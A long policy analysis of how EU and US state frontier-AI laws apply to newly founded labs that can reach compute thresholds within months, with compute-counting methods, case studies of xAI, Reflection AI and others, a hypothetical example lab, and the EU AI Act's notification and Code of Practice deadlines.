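# Regulating new AI labs that reach frontier scale within months

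## How quickly a new lab can reach frontier scale

Frontier AI regulation is the set of rules for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. So far it consists mainly of the European Union's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and many developers have also made voluntary safety commitments. Lawmakers wanted to spare the many smaller companies that build modest models or sell products based on other companies' models, so they tied the heaviest duties to signs of size: the computation used to train a model, the developer's revenue, and whether a model is on the market.

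Those signs work reasonably well for a company like Google, which was enormous long before it trained a frontier model, but less well for a newcomer. Investors now put a billion dollars into AI companies that are a few months old, and the owners of large data centres will rent these companies tens of thousands of chips. Such a company could have forty employees, no product and no revenue, and already have a model capable of serious harm, such as one that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon or can break into computer networks. How early its legal duties begin depends on which sign lawmakers chose and when the company first shows it.

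### Basic terms

A *FLOP* is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. To train a model, a developer feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. This whole process is a *training run*, and a large one occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The total number of FLOPs in the run is the model's *training compute*, a rough proxy for what the model can do. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report from a research institute that tracks AI development, cites the link between training compute and scores on standard tests as one reason lawmakers use this measure.

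The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a *systemic-risk model*, the class with the heaviest duties. The threshold in the US state laws is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, and a *frontier training run* is one planned to exceed that higher threshold. The state laws define a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above it, and a *large frontier developer* as one that also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

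A *trigger* is a fact that makes a duty apply to a company, such as an amount of compute, a sum of revenue or the release of a model. One common duty is to write a *safety framework*, the company's own account of how it tests for severe risks, which results require safeguards, and who decides. A *young lab* is a company that plans or starts its first frontier training run within about three years of its founding.

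### From funding to revenue

New labs tend to follow the same sequence. The founders raise money and sign a contract with a *compute provider*, a company that rents out or operates data centres. Their researchers run small experiments to decide how many parameters, how much data, and how many chips and weeks the first big training run will use. Some days or weeks after that run begins, the total compute it has used passes 10^25 FLOP, and then perhaps 10^26. After the run ends, staff start using the model inside the company, often while they are still refining and testing it. The lab then releases the model to customers and, last of all, earns revenue from it.

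Outsiders can observe some steps toward frontier scale more easily than others. Funding usually makes the news, but not always. When Reflection AI, a New York start-up, raised roughly $2.5 billion in March 2026, the round drew so little coverage that Wikipedia kept listing the previous one as its latest, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The two companies that sign a compute contract know about it, the press sometimes does, and a government could require the provider to report it. The planned size of a training run and the moment it crosses a threshold appear only in the lab's internal records. Nothing public has to happen between the funding announcement and the model's release, and by then the company may have had the model for months.

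### The time to a threshold

The wait between the start of a run and the crossing of a threshold follows from a short formula:

time = FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation)

Peak speed is the most arithmetic a chip could do per second if it never paused. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed chips reach in practice. It is always well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data from each other and because hardware breaks. Effective speed is peak speed multiplied by utilisation.

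If each chip has an effective speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, 20,000 chips together perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. At that rate, they reach 10^25 FLOP in a little under 6 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days.

The assumed speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip fits recent hardware. NVIDIA trained a copy of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 of its GB300 chips and reached about 1.65 × 10^15 FLOP per second on each. With JAX, which is different training software, the same chips reached 1.03 × 10^15. Both figures are measured speeds that already account for utilisation, but they are a manufacturer's showcase results. NVIDIA kept 97 to 98.5 per cent of the speed per chip when it went from 256 chips to 1,024. A cluster of 20,000 chips is about twenty times larger again, with more failures and more traffic between machines. The assumed speed is about 60 per cent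 of NVIDIA's higher result, which leaves some room for those losses.

A real run on older chips gives a lower number. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained its model Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, using 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024. That works out to an effective 5.6 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip. An H100's peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is close to 10^15, which would mean a utilisation of nearly 60 per cent. That is suspiciously high, since Meta reported around 40 per cent for its Llama 3 model. xAI may have run its chips unusually well or used faster, less precise arithmetic, or the estimates may be off. Epoch AI derives both from vague public statements by xAI and warns that the uncertainty is significant.

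| Chips | Effective speed of each (FLOP per second) | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,500 | 10^15 | 11 | 110 |
| 20,000 | 6.1 × 10^14 (NVIDIA's earlier result on its GB200 chip) | 10 | 95 |
| 20,000 | 10^15 | 6 | 58 |
| 20,000 | 1.65 × 10^15 (NVIDIA's record) | 3.5 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 5.6 × 10^14 (H100, from the Grok 4 estimates) | 2 | 21 |

With 20,000 modern chips, a new lab would therefore plausibly need one to three months to reach 10^26 FLOP, and days to reach the EU's lower threshold of 10^25.

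Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $490 million, based on a rental price of roughly $2 per chip-hour. At the same rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $100 million. That covers only the final run, not salaries, data or the many earlier experiments, and newer chips change both the price and the speed. Still, a lab with $1 billion can afford several runs of that size.

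The formula assumes that the chips run steadily from the first day, and it leaves out the preparation beforehand and the refinement afterwards. FutureSearch, writing about Reflection, remarks that nobody fits both the main stage of a frontier run and the later refinement of the model into a single quarter. That seems right for how long it takes to make a product. It matters less for a legal threshold, because the total compute can pass 10^26 in the middle of the main stage, long before the product is finished.

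### What new labs have done

xAI is the clearest case of a young lab that reached frontier scale. Elon Musk founded it in 2023. Its Colossus cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, came online at the start of September 2024 with 100,000 H100 chips, and Musk put the construction time at 122 days, as Fortune (2024) reported. People had told the company to expect 24 months, according to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, and it then needed only 92 more days to double the cluster to 200,000 chips. xAI trained Grok 3 on the first 100,000. Musk said that the main stage of training took ten times the compute of Grok 2, the model before it, as Tom's Hardware reported.

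In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's data with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The release came about two years after xAI was founded, but only about five months after its Colossus cluster came online. If all 100,000 chips worked on the training run at the speed estimated for Grok 4, they would have passed 10^26 FLOP after about three weeks. An authority that first noticed xAI when Colossus came online would have had very little time to act.

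Inflection AI passed the EU's lower threshold before xAI did, and without the data centre and the backing from one of the world's richest people that might make xAI a special case. The company was less than two years old when it announced Inflection-2 in late 2023, and Epoch AI counts the model among the early ones known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Since then, renting has replaced building data centres as the quick way to get chips.

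Reflection AI is an example of a new lab that rents its computing power. Two former Google DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded it in March 2024 (Forlini, 2026, *Nvidia-backed Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). For a year it built coding agents in secret. FutureSearch's timeline lists $130 million of funding announced in March 2025, $2 billion in October 2025, and a little-noticed $2.5 billion in March 2026. In June 2026 Reflection agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for GB300 chips at the Colossus 2 data centre, from 1 July 2026 through 2029. The payments add up to about $6.3 billion, according to Constantin (2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). A further $1 billion deal, with the cloud company Nebius, followed in July.

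At the Grok 4 price, one month of the SpaceX rent would buy about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Reflection has not yet spent the rent on a training run of that size. It unveiled its first model, Beam, on 5 October 2026 and released the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download on 16 October. Accounts of the training differ. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes* that it lasted two months on several thousand chips. VentureBeat's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (2026) describes four weeks on 10,500 GB300s for reinforcement learning alone, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. FutureSearch, citing Reflection's technical report, calls Beam a quick preview trained in under four weeks on fairly modest compute. By any of these accounts, the total is below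 10^26 FLOP.

A larger model may change that. Reflection plans one for early 2027, when the company will be almost three years old, according to a report in The Information, a technology news site, cited by FutureSearch. Reflection's revenue will very probably still be small. FutureSearch's median forecast for the end of 2027 is an annual rate of $60 million, with a range from $5 million to $380 million. Even the top of that range is below the $500 million in the state laws' definition of a large frontier developer, and far below the $1.8 billion a year in rent for chips from SpaceX alone. These are one forecaster's numbers, and FutureSearch notes that government deals could add $100 million overnight.

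The rental contract runs to 2029, but it doesn't establish how much Reflection will train. After the first three months, either side can end it on 90 days' notice, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX*. Reflection may therefore use it for many large training runs, only one, or none.

Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in its first funding round in July 2025 (Dataconomy, 2025) and unveiled its first model, Inkling, a year later. In March 2026, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced a partnership with Nvidia for at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin systems, partly for "frontier model training", with the first deployment planned for early 2027. The biggest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws about 1.1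 gigawatts and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. That many H100s working on a single run at the Grok 4 speed would pass 10^26 FLOP in three days. A lab is unlikely to use a whole site like that for one run, and part of Thinking Machines Lab's gigawatt will serve customers, but a tenth of the New Carlisle site's capacity would still pass 10^26 FLOP in a month.

Three newer companies have the money but have said little about the size of their training runs. Recursive Superintelligence came out of stealth in May 2026 with $650 million and about 25 employees. It then committed about $410 million, nearly two-thirds of its funds, to one multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business, and said it would never sign a smaller one. Dina (2026) reports in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal* that the chips are for a system that does AI research by itself: it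 proposes a change, runs the experiment, checks the result and picks the next one. In principle, $410 million would buy about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in a single training run, but the plan as described sounds more like thousands of small runs.

Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced Discovery Loop on 5 August 2026 with three colleagues, according to their law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026). By 2 December the company had raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and employed 43 people. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) writes that the company runs experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations" and has completed more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which AI agents work on the company's own models and infrastructure. The post does not give the size of any training run.

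Internal use is central to the plans of both Recursive and Discovery Loop. Each wants to build AI that improves AI, so a model at either company could do its most consequential work before any customer uses it. Rules triggered by a model's release are a poor fit for such companies because they could take effect too late.

A new lab can raise a lot of money without doing a giant training run, as Mirendil did. The company launched on 24 June 2026 with $200 million, at a valuation of $1 billion according to SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026), and announced another $1 billion five months later. In between, one researcher working with AI agents trained its first model, Mirendil-Base, from scratch in three and a half months. Computing cost under $10 million, including experiments, data processing and the agents themselves, according to *Mirendil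 raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026). At the Grok 4 price, $10 million buys about 10^25 FLOP, so the final run was almost certainly far below 10^26 and probably below the EU's threshold too. Mirendil's platform also runs models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which reduces the company's need to train its own.

Of these new labs, only xAI is known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Beam and Mirendil-Base fall below that level. It is unclear whether Thinking Machines Lab, Recursive and Discovery Loop have reached it, because their announcements give figures for dollars, staff and gigawatts, and estimating the size of a training run from those requires guessing how each company will divide its chips.

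Many well-funded labs may never cross the compute threshold. Some will spend their compute on experiments or on serving customers. Others will train more efficiently, so they can build a strong model with an amount of compute that used to produce a weak one. The start-up Magic, for example, advertises a more than tenfold gain in training efficiency in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*. Still others will run out of money or end their contracts early. Funding alone is therefore a poor way for regulators to predict which labs will cross the threshold.

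The 10^26 FLOP line is also getting easier to cross. The compute used in the largest language-model runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Grok 4 has already used five times that threshold. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above the line by the start of 2027 (10 in its cautious scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. Those counts cover only publicly known models. Epoch AI notes that models enter its data some time after their training runs, and that models nobody discloses never enter it.

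### The example lab

Using one hypothetical company with fixed dates, the *example lab*, makes it easier to compare laws with different triggers. The lab rents 20,000 chips, each with an effective speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and uses all of them for its first run.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | Founding |
| 1 April 2027 | The lab raises $1 billion |
| 1 June 2027 | It signs the contract for its chips |
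| 1 August 2027 | It fixes the size of the run at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 September 2027 | The run begins |
| About 6 September 2027 | The total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| About 28 October 2027 | The total passes 10^26 FLOP |
| About 26 November 2027 | The run ends at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 December 2027 | Staff begin to use the model internally |
| 1 March 2028 | The lab releases the model in the EU and the US |
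| Calendar year 2028 | Revenue of $200 million |
| Calendar year 2029 | Revenue of $800 million |

Most of these numbers have a precedent. Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion within four months of its launch, and Mirendil raised the same total within five. Twenty thousand chips is about twice the number Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning and a fifth of the number in the first Colossus. At the Grok 4 price, the run costs about $150 million, which leaves most of the billion for staff and experiments. Six months from the start of the run to release is slightly longer than xAI took to get from a working cluster to Grok 3.

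The aggressive assumption is that the example lab begins a frontier run eight months after its founding, which no company is known to have done. xAI had existed for well over a year when it switched on Colossus, and Reflection took two and a half years to produce a model below the line. Experienced teams that hire quickly and rent their chips could plausibly move faster, and the example of Mirendil's single researcher suggests that AI agents now do much of the preparatory work. Even so, the start date may well be a year too early. Moving it back would delay every later row of the table by the same amount, but the run would still finish before the lab had its first customer or any revenue.

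The laws have to work within the following intervals. The run starts 31 days after the decision on its size, and its total compute passes the EU's threshold less than a week later. The lab has a model above 10^26 FLOP for four months before the public can use it, and its own staff use it for three of those months. The lab's first calendar year with more than $500 million in revenue ends on 31 December 2029, 26 months after the run crossed the threshold.

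## How training compute is counted, and what falls below the thresholds

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it, because they have to rent the chips. This is one of the main reasons training compute appeals to lawmakers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, compares it with the alternatives. A model's scores on safety tests exist only after training, and the number of its users only after release, so a rule based on either comes too late to shape the training.

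Outsiders can also check compute, in principle, because the company that runs the data centre knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. Bommasani and colleagues mention an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and few showed any sign of complying. For the example lab's first run, the data centre's records would show about 42 million chip-hours. An auditor could use that figure to calculate the most arithmetic the chips could have done, but could not tell from it whether all of that arithmetic went into one model.

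### The two counting methods

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods and let developers choose. The hardware method uses the same relation that gives the time to a threshold, solved for compute:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, training a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50 per cent, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

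The architecture method starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD floating-point operations (FLOP), where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of words that the model reads. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

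The Commission gives this shortcut for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they consist of many small sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, P has to be the number of *active* parameters, those that a single token uses. Using the total instead can overestimate the compute twentyfold.

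The Commission wants an estimate accurate to within 30 per cent, whichever method a developer picks. Every operation counts the same, however precise the arithmetic, so a lab that switches to faster, less precise arithmetic reaches the threshold sooner.

### What goes into the total

A modern model goes through several stages after pre-training, its first big run, and its total training compute depends on which stages count. For the EU threshold, the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning. It also includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training text that another model wrote), unless that text is publicly accessible. If a lab generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

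Under California's frontier AI law, total training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

| Type of compute | EU guidelines | California's statute |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating private synthetic data | Included, even for discarded samples | No rule |
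| Safety tests and other evaluations | Excluded | No rule |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Excluded | No rule |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | Excluded | No rule |
| Error margin | 30 per cent | No rule |

A lab close to 10^26 FLOP could thus leave data generation out of its California count and argue that the statute allows it. But California counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the EU threshold covers only floating-point operations. These differences matter little for a lab that plans to exceed the threshold by 50%, like the example lab, but could matter a lot for one that plans to stop just short of it.

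### The compute behind Beam

Reflection AI has published enough about Beam for an outsider to try both methods. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, 23.4 billion of them active, according to EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026). Reflection pre-trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens with 6,144 chips in under four weeks, Deutscher reports in *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (2026).

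The architecture method gives 6 × 23.4 × 10^9 × 23.8 × 10^12, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Using total instead of active parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

The hardware method requires the chips' effective speed, which the published accounts leave out. At the 10^15 FLOP per second assumed for the example lab, 6,144 chips would perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in four weeks, more than four times the architecture estimate. The two estimates agree only if each chip averaged about 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is possible because chips training sparse models spend a lot of time moving data between them. The architecture estimate is more reliable here because it doesn't depend on a guess about speed.

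The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. VentureBeat reports more than 100 million *rollouts*, complete attempts at a task, over four weeks on 10,500 chips. If each chip ran at the same 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, this stage took 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP and brings Beam's total to about 9 × 10^24. At a slightly higher rate, 2.6 × 10^14 per chip, Beam would be over the EU threshold.

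Counting tokens offers a check. The longest rollouts had 256,000 tokens, according to *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Reflection's launch post. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, and training on it takes about 6 more. A hundred million rollouts of the maximum length would need 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Most were surely shorter, and at an average of 50,000 tokens the total would be about 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

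| Estimate for Beam | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, average rollout of 50,000 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.9 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Tokens, every rollout at maximum length | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 |
| Chips at 2.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Chips at 10^15 FLOP per second | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |

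Beam is therefore probably below the EU threshold and certainly far below 10^26. The public numbers can't confirm that it is below the EU threshold because they leave out an intermediate stage, in which Reflection trained Beam to handle longer texts, and the extra arithmetic that long texts require. Reflection can settle the matter from its logs, but an authority would need more than press reports to do so.

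### Strong models below the threshold

Park reports that Beam scored 80.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents that work on a computer's command line. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling scored 63.8, and the strongest open Chinese models scored between 88 and 91. A young lab can thus get fairly close to the best open models with a tenth or less of the compute threshold in the state laws, and it can combine several methods to do so.

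**Efficient architectures.** Beam reduces its training compute through sparsity. With 23.4 billion active parameters, its pre-training would reach 10^25 FLOP only after 71 trillion tokens, three times what Beam used. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would get there after 3.3 trillion. MAI-Thinking-1, a model from Microsoft AI (2026), activates 35 billion of its trillion parameters and scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. Microsoft trained it from scratch, without using other companies' models as teachers. *INTELLECT-3*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, reports that a model with 12 billion active parameters out of 106 billion outperforms many larger ones in mathematics, code and science. Sparsity lowers the compute per token, but a lab can then train on more tokens, so a sparse model can still exceed a threshold.

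A lab can build on an open model that another company has already pre-trained. The *Thomson Technical Report* describes how a Thomson Reuters team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists reworked Qwen3.5-397B, an open Chinese model. The team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. Even if all 368 had run for a year at the speed Nvidia measured on its similar GB200, they would have performed only about 7 × 10^24 FLOP.

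The EU guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training, as HackerNoon's *EU Doubles Down on AI Red Tape* explains. Most modified models will stay below that threshold. California's wording is less clear about whose compute counts. A lab that fine-tunes someone else's 10^26 FLOP model might have to count the original training compute as well as its own, or only its own.

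**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can take little compute. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own much larger R1, and the small model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024. The same Qwen model reached 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. If the examples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, excluding the original pre-training, which is less than a six-thousandth of the EU threshold.

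When a model is trained on examples written by a stronger model, the European Commission excludes the compute that trained the stronger model and counts the compute used to write the examples only if they are private. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, writes a trillion tokens of private training data for a student model with 20 billion parameters. Writing the tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and training the student on them takes 1.2 × 10^23. Together these add about 3 per cent of the EU threshold to the student's total, even though the student's skills come partly from a training run that used twenty times the threshold.

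A model can also do better if it uses more computation when answering, by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times. OpenAI's o1 solved 74 per cent of the 2024 AIME with one attempt per problem. The same trained model reached 83 per cent with 64 attempts and a vote among the answers, and 93 per cent with 1,000 attempts and a program to pick the best one. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a skill that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that does more computation when used. Ansari finds no existing threshold that counts compute at the time of use.

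This method uses more compute for every question, so it is an expensive way to serve millions of customers. It is much better suited to a lab that wants to run a few thousand agents for its own research. The example lab can use its 20,000 chips for this once it finishes training.

Open models and distillation depend on someone else having done a large training run first, so a lab that relies only on them tends to stay somewhat behind the frontier. Efficient architectures and extra computation at the time of use don't have this limit, but the largest labs use them too, on top of far more training compute. The models with the most dangerous new abilities are therefore still likely to exceed the thresholds, and models trained with less compute are likely to reach similar abilities later.

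### How many models the thresholds cover

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models that it believed were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Only a few of them were above 10^26. Both groups must be larger by now.

Like Epoch AI, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning make projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. They also estimate that a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date would catch a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year.

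The largest training runs grow by a factor of five a year, or tenfold in about 17 months, so a fixed threshold that covers only the leading developers when a legislature debates it will cover many ordinary developers a few years later. The Commission can raise the EU threshold without a new law, but each increase would let more models of a given capability go unexamined.

### Compute as a first filter

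The computer scientist Sara Hooker, whose work Ansari summarises, argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not reliably bring more risk. Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this. They note that text, image and video models need very different amounts of compute, that better algorithms make thresholds obsolete, and that compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model. They add that distillation and synthetic data complicate the accounting. The Beam estimate shows that reinforcement learning does too.

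They conclude that compute should not be the only criterion, but that if lawmakers use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter for identifying developers who deserve a closer look. Ansari takes nearly the same position, calling thresholds necessary but insufficient. Bommasani and colleagues are more critical of general measures of company size, such as headcount, because small companies can build influential and risky models. The same concern applies to the state laws' revenue test.

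The filter argument is convincing for young labs, mainly because of timing. An authority that wants to know about the example lab in August 2027 has no test results, customers or revenue to assess, but it can have the number of FLOP the lab plans to use. A false alarm is also a small burden if crossing the threshold first leads to a short report and a conversation with the authority, and a larger one if it immediately brings a full set of duties.

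Harmful models below the compute threshold are a harder problem than harmless models above it. A review can correct the decision to include a harmless model, but nobody reviews the models that fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful models, but also many more harmless ones. Rules could cover some of the rest based on test results or an official decision about a particular model, though usually only after the model exists.

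### Compute used and compute intended

Even with a perfectly accurate count, a rule based on compute used applies too late, because the total passes the threshold only after training has begun. For the example lab, the rule would apply from about 6 September 2027 if the threshold were 10^25 FLOP, and from about 28 October if it were 10^26. A lower threshold would bring the date forward, but never to before the start of the run.

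A rule that counts intended compute can apply as soon as the lab has a plan, on 1 August. The EU's duty to notify works this way because it covers a developer who knows that a model will meet the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate the total before they start the large pre-training run. California's definition of a frontier developer also counts compute that a company intends to use, but only once the company has begun to train the model. The example lab would meet that definition on 1 September, eight weeks before its total passes 10^26 FLOP.

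It is harder to prove how much compute a lab intended to use than how much it used. A lab could plan a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, stay outside the state laws, and extend the run once the results look good. Reinforcement learning makes such changes of plan likely even in an honest company. Park reports that Reflection found Beam kept improving as it added compute. If the estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for Beam is right, about five more days of reinforcement learning would have taken it over the EU threshold. To address this, the Commission has developers whose estimates fall below the threshold keep tracking their compute during and after training, and notify it if the forecast changes.

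An authority can also compare the lab's plan with its rental contract. The example lab's 20,000 chips could reach 10^26 FLOP in 58 days, so the authority would have reason to question a plan to stay below that if the contract ran for several years. The contract wouldn't prove that the lab intended to exceed 10^26 FLOP, because the lab could use the same chips to serve customers or run thousands of small experiments. A rule about intended compute therefore works best together with one about compute used, so that the authority can act before training and check later whether the lab kept to its plan.

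## The EU AI Act's two-week notification rule

Article 52 of the EU AI Act gives a developer two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP of training compute. A lab can know from its own plans that a run will pass that threshold, so the two weeks can begin, and even end, before training starts. But the Act regulates companies that place models on the European market. A lab in its first year may have nothing on any market, so it is unclear whether the early deadline binds such a lab.

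### From the threshold to the duties

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As a proxy for that comparison, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has such capabilities.

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks for the compute estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of how the provider arrived at it, but not for safety plans or test results. Providers email the notice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose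 models, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's summary.

A provider may argue, when it submits the notice, that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider has to supply evidence, such as test scores or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of its scores based on smaller models. Planned safeguards don't support the argument, because in the Commission's view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The duties continue until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument, and Article 52 sets no deadline for its answer.

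A young lab might have a reasonable case. The Commission says it will not treat "the most advanced models" as a fixed level of capability. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it will exceed 10^28 FLOP by mid-2027, more than 80 times the example lab's 1.5 × 10^26. But the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and the example lab's training compute would be 15 times the threshold. The lab would also have to tell the Commission that its model will trail the frontier while telling investors the opposite.

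The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice want the Commission to make such challenges quick and reliable. In a statement printed with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, they write that they had only about 5 to 15 companies in mind and worry that the threshold may soon cover far more than the most advanced models.

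If the presumption stands, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The Commission applies these duties from the moment the model meets the condition in Article 51, which for a presumed model is when its compute passes 10^25 FLOP. It also holds that the provider must manage risks over the model's whole life, which begins with the large pre-training run and does not include small experiments before it.

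### What counts as knowing

The Commission bases its reading of "becomes known" on recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. According to the recital, developers who allocate their compute in advance can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's training compute before the large pre-training run. If that estimate is above the threshold, the two-week notification period begins.

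According to the guidelines, a lab may have to give notice once it can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to pass the threshold. This test is easy to apply to a run planned at fifteen times the threshold, but much harder to apply to a model that ends just below it, as Reflection's Beam may have done. Whether the lab should have foreseen a crossing could then depend on how much reinforcement learning it expected to do, which its own researchers may not have agreed on.

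The date on which a lab knew its model would reach the threshold is recorded, if anywhere, in the lab's compute budgets, board papers and staff messages. A lab could try to postpone that date by never writing down an estimate. The Commission expects providers to document their estimates and assumptions, so missing records would look bad, but the AI Office can't request records from a lab it doesn't know about.

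### The Code of Practice's deadlines

Article 55 sets no deadlines for tests or documents, but the Code of Practice does for companies that choose to sign it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

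| Step | Deadline | Runs from |
|---|---|---|
| Company approves its safety framework | Four weeks after notice and at least two weeks before release, so whichever comes first | Notice and release |
| AI Office receives the unredacted framework | Five business days after approval | Approval |
| Company completes a full risk assessment | Before release | Release |
| AI Office receives the model report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Release |

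The Code requires a company's safety framework to define levels of risk by what a model can do, tie safeguards to those levels, and estimate when the company will reach the next one. The model report covers one model and contains the test results, the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and an account of how staff have used the model, including to develop other models. A company can send the report late only if the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company promptly provides an interim version with its main reasons for judging the risks acceptable.

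Signatories also make commitments that apply before release. They run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as certain amounts of training compute. They protect the unreleased weights from theft, unless a model that anyone can download is already more capable. They continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But the AI Office receives the detailed results only around the time of release, so a company that first uses its model internally for six months can keep them to itself for that long, unless the AI Office asks for them.

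Smaller signatories get some relief, though none of it extends a deadline. They may put less detail in the model report, and a single board member can oversee risk where a larger company would need a committee. They can also ask the AI Office for help with finding outside testers and monitoring a model after release.

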